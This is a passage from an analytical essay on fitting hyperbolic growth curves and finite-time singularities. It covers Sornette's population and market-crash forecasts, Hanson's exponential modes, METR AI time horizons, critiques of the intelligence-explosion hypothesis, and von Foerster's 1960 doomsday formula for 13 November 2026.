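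To see how stable the population date was, they refitted the curve after leaving out some of the earliest or latest points. The headline figure of 2052 ± 10 is roughly the range of seven of these fits. It leaves out an eighth that used data only up to 1970, and it is not a statistical margin of error. Leaving out the early centuries made little difference. The fits that stop at different dates are more revealing:

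| Last year of data | Fitted critical time | Years still to go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| 1999 | 2062 | 62 |

If the population had been following a hyperbola towards a fixed date, the last column should have fallen by about 30 years. Instead, the singularity stayed roughly 60 years away. This tends to happen with a hyperbolic fit once growth has stopped accelerating, because the time left is 1/(δr), where r is the current growth rate, and it doesn't shrink unless r rises.

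### What the new regime would be

Johansen and Sornette made one firm prediction, which was that the end of the present era would be irreversible and that no familiar kind of innovation could postpone it, because innovation is part of the feedback that produces the singularity. A new way to mine the oceans, for example, would only add to the acceleration.

They were much less definite about what comes next. In their gloomiest scenario, humanity enters a severe recession as it kills the planet, perhaps with rich communities living behind fortifications. In a happier one, the population is stable, industry is clean, and the economy is built around knowledge, which people can share without using it up. They also suggested that a massive transfer of resources to poorer countries might prevent the singularity. If people learned to colonise other planets, growth could accelerate again and end in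 a new singularity centuries later.

These outcomes have very little in common. In one, world output would collapse, and in another it would eventually grow faster than ever. When a neck of liquid breaks, the flow just before the break determines the flow just after it, but nothing in the population curve determines what follows the critical time. Even a government that knew correctly when the change would come would not know whether to prepare for famine or prosperity.

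### Why a crash is likely but not certain

Markets are a better test of the idea because bubbles are common and end within a few years. In the model that Johansen, Olivier Ledoit and Sornette developed in the late 1990s, ordinary traders copy one another. The more closely they do so, the greater the danger that they will all sell at once. Better-informed investors see this danger and hold the shares only if the price rises fast enough to compensate them, so the price accelerates as the danger grows. If a crash would wipe out 20% of the price, these investors need an extra gain of about 0.2% in a week when the chance of a crash is 1%, and about 2% when the chance is 10%.

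In this model, a crash is most likely at the critical time, but it is not certain. If everyone knew the date of a crash, investors would sell the day before, and the crash would come early. A bubble can also burst before the critical time or deflate gradually. *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets* gives a preliminary estimate that about a third of bubbles end without a crash. It compares a mature bubble to a ruler balanced upright on a fingertip. Any draught can knock the ruler over, so identifying the one that did explains little about why it fell.

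In *Diagnostics of Rational Expectation Financial Bubbles with Stochastic Mean-Reverting Termination Times* (2009), Lin and Sornette make a bubble's critical time uncertain. It shifts a little every day as news arrives, but tends to drift back towards an average. Investors know they are in a bubble but disagree about when it will end. Because they plan to leave at different times, they never sell together early on, and the bubble lasts almost until its theoretical end. The price never reaches infinity, because the risk of a crash also becomes infinite as the critical time approaches. Lin and Sornette therefore call the critical time "ghost-like". They add that a different regime "with unspecified characteristics" follows the end of a bubble.

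Economists usually define a bubble as a price above an asset's true value, which nobody can observe directly. Lin and Sornette instead define it as a period of faster-than-exponential growth that would end in a singularity if nothing interrupted it. Anyone can look for such growth in a price chart, although good news about a company could in principle produce the same shape.

### How the forecasts have done

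Lin and Sornette tested their model on American and Hong Kong share prices from the 1980s to 2008. They moved a window of 750 trading days, about three years, along each series and calculated the critical time that each day's price in the window implied. They raised an alarm if the implied dates fluctuated around an average rather than drifting, the feedback was strong enough for a singularity, and the average date was less than 750 trading days ahead.

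Groups of alarms preceded the S&P 500's crash of October 1987 and its declines of 1990, 1998 and 2000. A small group appeared in September 2005, two years before the market peaked in October 2007, but then disappeared, which Lin and Sornette count as a failure of the method. There were also false alarms for the Nasdaq in 1994 and Hong Kong in 2001. A second version of the model, in which the price stays finite and only its growth rate diverges, identified the S&P 500's October 1987 crash and October 2007 peak almost to the day. It also gave three false alarms, which went away when Lin and Sornette required stronger feedback.

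These results look better than they are. The five S&P 500 downturns came so close together that about half of the days on which an alarm was possible fell within 750 trading days of the next downturn, so random alarms would have been "right" about half the time. The second version had a much tighter deadline and is more impressive, but its thresholds were set with the crash dates already known.

Forecasts made in advance avoid this problem. *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets* describes two from Sornette's group, for the peak in the oil price in July 2008 and the fall of the Shanghai market in August 2009. The oil forecast was already under way in May 2008, and Sornette's *Black Swans, Dragons-Kings and PREDICTION* shows fits that stop on 27 May, about six weeks before the peak. The group later reported a public warning about the Chinese bubble that burst in June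 2015. The group chose to write about these three successes, so they cannot show how often its warnings fail.

The group designed an experiment to deal with this problem. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) identified four bubbles in November and December 2009. They at first published only a digital fingerprint of each forecast, then released the forecasts the following May. The fingerprints proved that the text had not changed, and they kept the assets secret so that the forecasts could not influence the market. A later volume, *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010), states the two hypotheses that researchers can diagnose bubbles before they end and can forecast the end better than chance. In it, the group also promises to report failures as well as successes. This is the right kind of test, but four forecasts are too few to settle much. If each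 had an even chance of coming true, all four would do so by luck one time in sixteen.

David Brée and Nathan Joseph, who were outside Sornette's group, found less support for the model. In *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (2013), they examined 11 crashes in Hong Kong between 1970 and 2008. Only seven had fits within the parameter ranges Sornette's group had specified, though the model could have predicted the market's fall in the 2008 crisis. They concluded that the data only partly support the model.

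The longest-running forecast is in the 2001 paper, where Johansen and Sornette extended their best Dow curve and found that it would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The Dow ended 2020 at about 30,600. It first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024. *Wall-Street-Schluss* (2026) reports a record close of 51,920.62 on 25 June 2026. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) puts the index at 50,935.33 on 1 December, about half the curve's value for that year.

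A plain exponential would have predicted the Dow better. The index rose from about 66 at the end of 1899 to about 11,500 at the end of 1999, or 5.3% a year. Continuing at that rate gives about 46,000 for December 2026. The index actually grew by 5.7% a year after 1999, while the fitted curve implied about 8.5%. Johansen and Sornette rightly warned readers to take the extrapolation near the singularity with a "hand-full of salt", since their curve ends in 2053 with the Dow at about 80 billion. But most of the predicted acceleration had already failed to appear by 2026, 27 years before that date.

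### Can anything refute a change of regime?

A defender could say that the Dow has entered the rounded-off part of its singularity, as Johansen and Sornette said of population. Population growth rates had peaked around 1970 and were falling when they wrote. They argued that real singularities are never perfectly sharp, and that the slowdown was a sign that humanity had entered the transition. Euler's disk, one of their examples, stops before its rolling rate becomes infinite.

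The problem is that the theory can then explain nearly everything. It treats accelerating growth as the approach to the singularity and any slowdown as the start of the transition. The market version also allows a bubble to end early or deflate without a crash. Sornette classifies crashes by whether the log-periodic pattern preceded them, attributing the 21 with the pattern to causes inside the market and the 10 without it to outside shocks. Unless someone can identify the outside shock independently, a crash that the model missed can be counted as one it was not supposed to predict.

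Physicists can use rounding as an explanation because they can calculate how much to expect. For a magnet, the width of the rounded peak follows from the number of atoms across the sample. Johansen and Sornette have no such formula for people. They argue that the transition is still sharp because the peak in 1970 came about 80 years before the critical time, only 4% of the two thousand years they studied. But that percentage depends on measuring from year 0. Measured from 1790, when their Dow series begins, the same 80 years are about 30% of the total. In the vortex and the disk, the theory fails when 1% or much less of the time before the singularity remains.

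Sornette's best reply is that data can contradict the theory before any predicted date arrives, because a fit can show whether growth is exponential or faster than exponential. Hüsler and Sornette (2011), in *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*, found such a negative result for recent population growth. For 1850 to 1965, a hyperbola with a critical time of 1988 fitted the population data clearly better than an exponential. For 1970 to 2008, the best hyperbola had a critical time of 3939 and fitted no better than an exponential, so they chose the simpler curve and concluded that the singular regime had ended.

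Hüsler and Sornette also answered demographers who had ridiculed earlier predictions of an infinite population. They argued that these critics had taken the singularity literally and missed that it was "the signature of a transition to a new regime". On this reading, the 1988 date correctly signalled a change of regime, since the acceleration ended well before then. The evidence would be stronger if someone had made the fit in 1965, because Hüsler and Sornette already knew when growth had slowed and ended their first period there.

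Their work on carbon dioxide shows how easily the diagnosis can change. In the 2011 version, they found that the amount in the atmosphere was accelerating "with no sign of abating", and a hyperbola fitted to the years since 1850 gave a critical time of 2129. Its squared error was only 12% lower than an exponential's, even though it had an extra adjustable parameter. When they published the study in 2014, they reported that the acceleration had lasted only until 1990 and that growth had been slowing since. By that account, the slowdown had been going on for two decades when they called the acceleration clear in 2011, so a diagnosis of this kind can be badly out of date even for a series that scientists measure every month.

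Sornette's view is much easier to refute in markets than in world population. A single bubble that deflates quietly proves nothing, but if a forecaster gives dates in advance for the end of many bubbles, anyone can count how often they end within those dates and compare the result with chance. *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets* compares this to weather forecasts, which are useful even though one wrong forecast of rain refutes nothing. World population offers only one case, so nobody can compile such a record for it.

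Johansen and Sornette claimed in 2001 that ordinary innovation cannot extend the present era past its critical time. They would be wrong if more inventions of the familiar kind kept world output accelerating through 2062, the end of their range for that time. A slowdown before then would fit their account, but it would also fit the view that output was never approaching a singularity.

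## The sceptical view that the blow-up comes from the curve or the measure

Anyone who thinks that world output was never approaching a singularity has to explain why it sped up so much over the long run. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, proposed that growth was exponential nearly all the time, and that its rate jumped only when farming took over from hunting and again when industry took over from farming. Output could therefore have accelerated without approaching a critical time.

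### Steps instead of a hyperbola

Hanson, an economist, fitted curves to 54 estimates of world product reaching back two million years. A sum of four exponentials had an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola. The terms double every 230,000 years (hunting), 860 years (farming), 58 years, and 15 years (industry). All four are present from the start, and total growth speeds up when a faster term, once too small to notice, becomes the largest. The 58-year term has no obvious meaning and seemed to Hanson only to smooth the transition to industry.

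The four exponentials' better fit is less impressive than it looks, because they have eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three. Forecasts are a fairer test. When Hanson refitted the four exponentials using only data up to 1900, they predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The hyperbola fitted to the full data reached infinity in 2004, but the world economy took 19 years to double after 2000, a little slower than the industrial exponential predicted.

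So the exponentials forecast better, but they don't make the future any calmer. Hanson preferred a version with three modes and adjustable transitions, in which each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If that pattern held once more, the economy would double about every two weeks, probably starting within a century. (This version has done worse than the simple sum. It has growth speeding up towards a doubling every 6.3 years, which hasn't happened.)

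Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that an endless cascade of such modes would also reach a singularity. In Hanson's preferred version, output doubles about eight or nine times in each mode, and each doubling takes less than a hundredth as long as in the mode before. The modes therefore get shorter, and their lengths have a finite sum, like the doubling times of a hyperbola. The steps correspond to an excess exponent δ of about 0.9. Roodman's smooth curve, fitted to data since 10,000 BCE, has a δ of 0.55 and a median blow-up date of 2047.

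Hanson thought it "quite unreasonable" to expect an infinite series of modes. He may well be right, but this is a judgement about limits to growth, and we can't infer from three past modes how many more there will be.

### Faster than exponential, with no end date

A curve can also accelerate smoothly forever without blowing up. According to Ord, Ray Kurzweil, the best-known popular writer on the technological singularity, suggested in 2003 that progress follows a rule of the form

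dA/dt = k·A·log A

where A is the level of technology. The percentage growth rate is k·log A, which rises without limit. By the integral test from earlier, a rule dA/dt = f(A) has a singularity only if the integral of 1/f(A), from the starting level A0 to infinity, is finite. (Growth must also never stall on the way up, so f has to stay positive.) With natural logarithms,

∫ dA/(A·ln A) = ln(ln A)

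As A grows, this passes every bound, though extremely slowly. The climb to infinity takes forever, so there is no singularity. The solution is ln A = ln A0·e^(kt), which is a double exponential, meaning that the logarithm of A grows exponentially. Squaring the logarithm in the rule changes the answer:

∫ dA/(A·(ln A)²) = −1/ln A

This approaches zero as A grows, so A reaches a singularity after a time of 1/(k·ln A0).

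The table compares five rules for a quantity that starts at about 2.72, where its natural logarithm is 1, and initially grows at 2% a year.

| Growth rule | Singularity | Reaches 1,000,000 times the start | Yearly growth rate by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | none | year 691 | 2% |
| A^1.05 | year 1,000 | year 499 | 4% |
| A·ln A | none | year 135 | 30% |
| A·(ln A)² | year 50 | year 47 | 439% |
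| A² | year 50 | 26 minutes before year 50 | 2,000,000% |

The double exponential has no singularity, but it reaches the millionfold level more than three centuries before the weak hyperbola, which has one. Whether a curve has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how fast it climbs over any range that a real system could cover.

The test is also hard for forecasters to apply because it depends on growth at levels that nobody has observed. Suppose that growth follows k·A² until A is a trillion times its present level and then settles at a constant percentage rate. No measurement below that level could distinguish this rule from a true hyperbola, yet only the hyperbola has a singularity. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of f, measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out a blow-up. Rising growth rates don't guarantee one, since a quantity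 that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on would still be finite at every date.

This is a serious problem for anyone who reads a critical time off a fitted hyperbola. But it doesn't support Kurzweil's reason for rejecting hyperbolic growth, which was that a finite world can't contain infinite knowledge. A double exponential also passes every finite limit, so by his argument both curves need a ceiling. A blog post, *singularity as phase transition* (2011), notes that Kurzweil derived hyperbolic growth in the appendix to his 2005 book, *The Singularity is Near*, and then dismissed it on these grounds. The book still predicts growth so steep that it will appear to "rupture the fabric of human history".

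A better argument for A·log A is that, if A is the number of AI researchers, each one's contribution might rise with log A because they learn a little from one another. Total progress would then follow Kurzweil's rule. Roodman also describes a 1988 model of population and technology by the economist Ronald Lee that grows as a double exponential. Ord thinks the range between exponential and singular growth is narrow in models like these, and that growth could easily drop out of it as ideas get harder to find, although a minimum time for each round of improvement would widen it greatly.

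### Infinities that come from the measure

Sometimes the infinity depends on the measure. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contains one infinity at the centre and another at the event horizon, the surface from which nothing can escape. In Schwarzschild's coordinates, a falling astronaut takes forever to reach the horizon, but by the astronaut's own watch the fall takes a finite time. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity at the horizon disappears in better coordinates. The curvature of space and time, which determines how strongly the black hole stretches the astronaut, is finite at the horizon and infinite at the centre in any coordinates. Physicists therefore call the horizon a coordinate singularity and the centre an essential singularity.

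Ord applies this distinction to a system's mean time between failures. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of failing in any given hour, and engineers reduce that chance linearly to zero over ten years. The mean time between failures is one divided by the hourly chance, so it is 10 hours at the start, 100 hours after nine years, 1,000 hours after 9.9 years, and infinite in year 10. This growth follows dx/dt = 0.01·x² exactly, the same equation as the population in the first worked example, but the machine's hourly reliability rises linearly from 90% to 100%.

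Taking logarithms would not have removed this infinity, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without bound also grows without bound. If x follows the hyperbolic equation, then B = ln x follows dB/dt = k·e^(δB), and B diverges at the same critical time as x. Ord calls two measures "similar" if unbounded growth in either one implies unbounded growth in the other. If one of two similar measures has a singularity, so does the other, but one can grow faster than exponentially when the other does not, since taking logarithms turns exponential growth into linear growth. Switching to a measure with a maximum value, such as a percentage, does remove the infinity.

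This argument is too broad because it could remove any singularity, including the real ones. If x blows up, 1 − 1/x stays below 1 until the critical time. A drop breaks from a tap whether a physicist plots the curvature of its neck, which becomes infinite, or the neck's radius, which falls to zero. The machine also undergoes a real change in year 10, when it stops failing. The sceptic has shown only that an infinite score need not mean an infinite improvement.

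This matters for AI because a widely used measure of progress resembles a mean time between failures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a curve to each model's success rate on software tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

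If longer tasks stopped being harder for a model, that curve might never cross 50%. Take an imaginary model that succeeds at 95% of one-minute tasks, and suppose that its developers gradually reduce the penalty it suffers each time the task length doubles:

| Penalty per doubling (in log-odds of success) | 50% time horizon | Success rate on eight-hour tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 59 minutes | 18% |
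| 0.25 | 59 hours | 67% |
| 0.1 | 1,400 years | 89% |
| 0 | infinite | 95% |

The last model has an infinite horizon and still fails one task in twenty. The definition of an infinite horizon therefore doesn't require perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark, although Ord equates the two. Ord also notes that a system with an infinite horizon might still lack abilities the benchmark doesn't test, such as creativity or learning continually from experience.

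METR's latest results show that these abilities are uneven. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models did worse at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

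Human completion time is also an uneven measure of how hard tasks are for AIs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AIs hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The horizon of an AI that improved at a steady pace would rise quickly through the easier range, so it would seem to accelerate and then slow down. So far this matters more for reading future data than for explaining a singularity in the existing data, because METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did.

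### How much evidence sustained acceleration needs

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) objects to the assumption that growth will keep accelerating. Thorstad considers it extraordinary to claim that machine intelligence will grow exponentially or hyperbolically through several orders of magnitude. Such a claim starts with a low probability and needs correspondingly strong evidence. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

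Thorstad argues that the evidence for such models covers too short a period. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that small differences in designers' ability produce large differences in what they design, citing Alan Turing and an average person as an example. Thorstad replies that this describes one moment early in the history of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries. Other fields became much less productive as they matured. For example, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Even a mild decline in productivity would add up over many rounds of self-improvement.

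In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) agree that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. They say that friction usually turns such growth into an S-curve long before the singularity, but that nobody knows where this will happen for AI research.

"Sustained" hyperbolic growth need not last long, because, as Ord noted, a hyperbola that soon stops fitting can still have covered a huge range. In the δ = 1 example, the rise from a thousand to a million times the starting level takes only about 18 days. This answers only half of Thorstad's objection, which is mainly about the range. A thousandfold rise takes ten doublings on any curve, and if ideas get harder to find with each doubling, the speed of the doublings makes no difference.

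Acceleration may also deserve a higher starting probability than this. Roodman argues that economic theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth, which standard models produce only if economists assume it. His argument supports taking acceleration seriously for the world economy, but it has little bearing on machine intelligence.

Thorstad's other evidence depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, which Thorstad takes as a sign that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. But Ord points out that these Elo ratings are logarithmic. A program that gains 100 points a year multiplies its odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.8 every year, which is exponential growth. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) attributes the general point about measurement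 to Toby Walsh, who used it against the idea of an intelligence explosion, but it applies equally to Thorstad's linear trends.

Thorstad also challenged defenders of the hypothesis to name a plausible metric that consistently grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, first published in 2025, is a reasonable candidate, although it covers a narrow set of tasks and the data so far support exponential rather than hyperbolic growth.

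Some defenders now make a more modest claim. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to such criticisms by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author, separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. Ord gives a simple case in which the danger doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, a decade of progress would take one year.

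### Telling an artefact from a signal

A critical time is much more credible if researchers know the feedback that produces it. Without a known mechanism, a hyperbola is just one of many curves that fit the data so far, and there is no reason to extrapolate it rather than another. Eggers could trust the equation for a thinning neck of liquid well beyond the range of any one experiment because it follows from surface tension and viscosity. He could also use the same forces to estimate where the equation fails.

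The divergence should also appear in every reasonable measure, meaning every measure that bears on the outcome in dispute. It can't appear in every possible measure, because someone can always invent a bounded one. For a black hole, curvature is a reasonable measure because it determines what happens to a falling object. For AI, a divergence in computing efficiency alone would not be enough because, as Ord notes, even a system with unlimited effective compute might do poorly at work whose quality no algorithm can check.

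Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, comes closer to meeting both conditions than a fitted curve does. The model specifies the feedback and tracks two quantities: the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform (capability) and the research it gets from each unit of compute on those tasks (efficiency). With chips and human researchers held fixed, growth keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough. The level of technology has no natural units, so Tadepalli expresses each of these requirements as a ratio that doesn't depend on the choice of units and must exceed one. The estimated ratios are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% range for efficiency of 0.45 to 2.52. Growth explodes in 49% of the simulations.

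In this model, sustained acceleration always ends in a singularity because Tadepalli assumes that technology acts through fixed powers at every level. The sceptic's objection to the choice of curve therefore applies to the singularity, but it is much weaker against the acceleration, which depends on ratios that researchers can estimate from current data.

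## World population and the singularity dated 13 November 2026

World population growth has a plausible feedback behind it, and its predicted critical time has already passed. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted nearly two thousand years of population estimates with a hyperbola that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. About 8.3 billion people were alive on that day, and the growth rate had been falling for more than half a century.

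### The formula and how seriously its authors meant it

Heinz von Foerster was a physicist with an interest in self-regulating systems, and all three authors worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. They started from the usual assumption that crowding slows a population down, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle, which compete for a fixed supply of food. People can communicate and form coalitions, and the authors imagined these coalitions growing until humanity acted as one player in a game against nature. If a bigger coalition plays this game better, growth should speed up as the population rises. They wrote this as

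dN/dt = a·N^(1/k)·N

where N is the population, a and k are constants, and 1/k is the excess exponent δ. They found 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s and dropped any that seemed to copy another. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with t in years. This makes δ about 1.01, almost exactly the simplest hyperbola (δ = 1). The typical gap between the formula and the estimates was about 7%.

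The fitted date of 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but it had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster and his co-authors also ran the formula backwards for fun, which put the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

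Von Foerster and his coauthors seem to have taken the year more seriously than the exact date. According to their calculations, Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But they didn't expect an infinite population. When the paper came out, TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that von Foerster was using the equation to draw attention to a warning. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who wanted people to act on population growth before finite resources forced them to.

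The paper predicted that food technology would keep up with population growth for at least three more generations, so humanity would run out of room rather than food. It proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or just over two children per family. The paper described this as extraordinarily difficult and mentioned proposals such as heavy taxes on larger families.

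### The headcount hid the change for decades

The table compares the formula with mid-year UN figures. The last figure comes from Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula divided by actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 | 0.93 |
| 1980 | 4.01 | 4.45 | 0.90 |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.17 | 1.14 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.02 | 1.60 |
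| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.89 | 3.6 |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.30 | 58 |

The formula is wrong even allowing for its margin of error. Moving the critical time five and a half years later, to 2032, without changing the other constants still gives 31 billion people for 2026.

The formula predicted the total population well for about forty years. Alan MacEachern, a historian at Western University in Canada, told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter only around 1993. The formula did less well on growth rates. In this table, the actual rates up to the 1980s come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the later ones are calculated from the UN figures.

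| Decade | Yearly growth in the formula | Actual yearly growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1950s | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 1960s | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970s | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980s | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990s | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2000s | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2010s | 9.3% | 1.2% |

The population growth rate peaked in the 1960s, just after the paper appeared. By then the population had been growing faster than the formula predicted for some time, and in 1970 it was about 12% above the prediction. The prediction caught up around 1993, a quarter of a century after the acceleration had ended. It was then closest to the actual population, matching it almost exactly, but the formula gave a growth rate of 3% a year when the real rate was about 1.5%.

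Formal statistical tests could also fail to detect the change. Kremer used data up to 1990 to test whether the relationship between population and its growth rate had broken down in 1970. The main version of the test found little evidence of a break, but Kremer still believed there had been one, for economic reasons.

### More people, more ideas, more people

Those reasons came from a model of why population growth had accelerated. Von Foerster and colleagues had offered only a loose argument about coalitions, which the economist Kremer replaced with two specific assumptions.

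The first comes from Thomas Malthus. Suppose that output is A·p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is the population, and α is below one because the amount of land is fixed. Income per person is then A·p^(α−1), which falls as the population grows. If people have more surviving children whenever income is above some basic level ȳ, the population grows until income is back at ȳ:

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

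Better technology therefore leads to more people and leaves them no richer. The second assumption is that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and that any number of people can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people then produce twice as many ideas, and technology grows at the rate g·p, where g is research productivity per person. Combining the two gives

dp/dt = (g/(1−α))·p²

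This is a hyperbola with δ = 1, very close to the 1960 fit.

Kremer checked the model against population estimates going back a million years. Annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people, and the fitted line passed close to zero, as the equation requires. This is partly the same evidence that von Foerster and colleagues had used, so Kremer's second test carries more weight. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the tiny Flinders Island from one another. If more people produce more ideas, technology should have advanced faster in the larger regions. By 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The Tasmanians had even lost the ability to make bone tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer puts the probability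 of this order arising by chance at 1 in 120. Five regions aren't many, and they differed in more than size, but the comparison supports the mechanism without relying on a fitted hyperbola.

So the population curve, unlike most fitted curves, had an explanation with independent support. The predicted date was still wrong, because the first of Kremer's assumptions stopped being true.

### The loop raised incomes, and higher incomes ended it

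In the simple model, population adjusts instantly to new technology. Real populations take time to grow, and as technological progress speeds up they fall behind it, so income per person starts to rise. Kremer's fuller model includes this delay. It also assumes that population growth rises with income in poor societies but falls with income in rich ones.

Kremer attributes the fall partly to higher wages, which make the time spent raising children more costly, especially as women's earnings rise, and partly to education, since parents tend to have fewer children as it increases. Demographers call this process the demographic transition, which the UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) describes as a shift towards longer lives and smaller families. Once income passes the level at which population growth is fastest, growth slows even though technology continues to improve. Kremer stresses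 that the cause is higher income and lower fertility, not overpopulation or environmental collapse. Shendruk (2026) reports in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. That is about the cut von Foerster and colleagues had wanted, and it came largely from families' own choices.

This cutoff acts on the growth rate, which explains why it came so long before the critical time. As in the first worked example, growth of 2% a year with δ = 1 always leaves 50 years. If 2% is about as fast as world population can grow before families start to shrink, the hyperbola has to fail about half a century before its singularity, whatever the date of the singularity. (The formula reaches 2% in 1977. The real population got there in the 1960s because it was growing faster than the formula.)

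A limit on the number of people would have taken effect much later. If the Earth could feed or hold at most 20 billion people and nothing else slowed growth, the population given by the formula would have reached that limit in 2017, only nine years before the singularity. The date would then have been a useful warning of famine or overcrowding, but it was a poor guide to the change that actually happened.

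### Two attempts to build the limit in

The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza tried to repair the hyperbola without modelling families at all. In the simplest hyperbola, the number of people added each year is C/(t_c − t)², where C is a constant, and this becomes infinite at t_c. Kapitza added a second term to the denominator:

dN/dt = C/((t_c − t)² + τ²)

Here τ is a time on the scale of a human generation or lifetime. When t_c is centuries away, τ makes almost no difference. Near t_c it keeps the yearly increase finite, and the population then levels off at π·C/τ. *Will the Population of Humanity in the Future be Stabilized?* gives Kapitza's values as τ = 42 years, t_c = 2007 and a final population of 14 billion.

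Golosovsky (2009), in *Models of the World human population growth*, notes that this change reproduces a peak in the growth rate and an eventual levelling off. But with Kapitza's constants, the growth rate peaks around 1989, two decades after the real peak.

Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, kept the hyperbola but smoothed it differently. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, plots one divided by the population, which turns a simple hyperbola into a straight line that hits zero at the critical time. The data from about 1800 to 2000 lie close to such a line, and it reaches zero in 2030. After 2000 they bend away from it. Yakovenko describes the bend with a curve that physicists use for quantities that approach each other without crossing:

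N = C/√((t_c − t)² + τ²)

The fit to data up to 2023 gives τ = 32 years. In this version, the population peaks at t_c and then falls as fast as it rose.

Yakovenko justifies the cutoff by analogy with turbulence, where large and small eddies follow the same pattern until they are small enough for viscosity to stop them. For population, the corresponding scale would be a human life. On a simple hyperbola, the time the population would take to grow by a factor of about 2.7 at its current rate equals the time left before the singularity, and Yakovenko doesn't expect this time to become much shorter than a lifetime. This is a sensible reason to expect hyperbolic growth to fail decades before 2026, and a physicist could have given it in 1960. But it doesn't fix the cutoff very precisely, since some countries have grown at 3% a year, which corresponds to a time of only 33 years.

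The two repaired curves make very different predictions. The table sets them beside the UN's figures, including the peak that the UN (2024) projects.

| | Growth rate peaks | Population in mid-2026 | What comes next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kapitza | about 1989, at 1.7% | 8.9 billion | levels off at 14 billion |
| Yakovenko | late 1990s, at 1.6% | 8.2 billion | peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030, then falls to 5.8 billion by 2062 |
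| UN | 1960s, at about 2% | 8.3 billion | peaks at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s |

Both curves give far better values for 2026 than the original formula. Although they match over most of the past and use similar values of τ, one ends with more than twice as many people as the other has in 2062. Their projections depend on how each author chose to round off the singularity.

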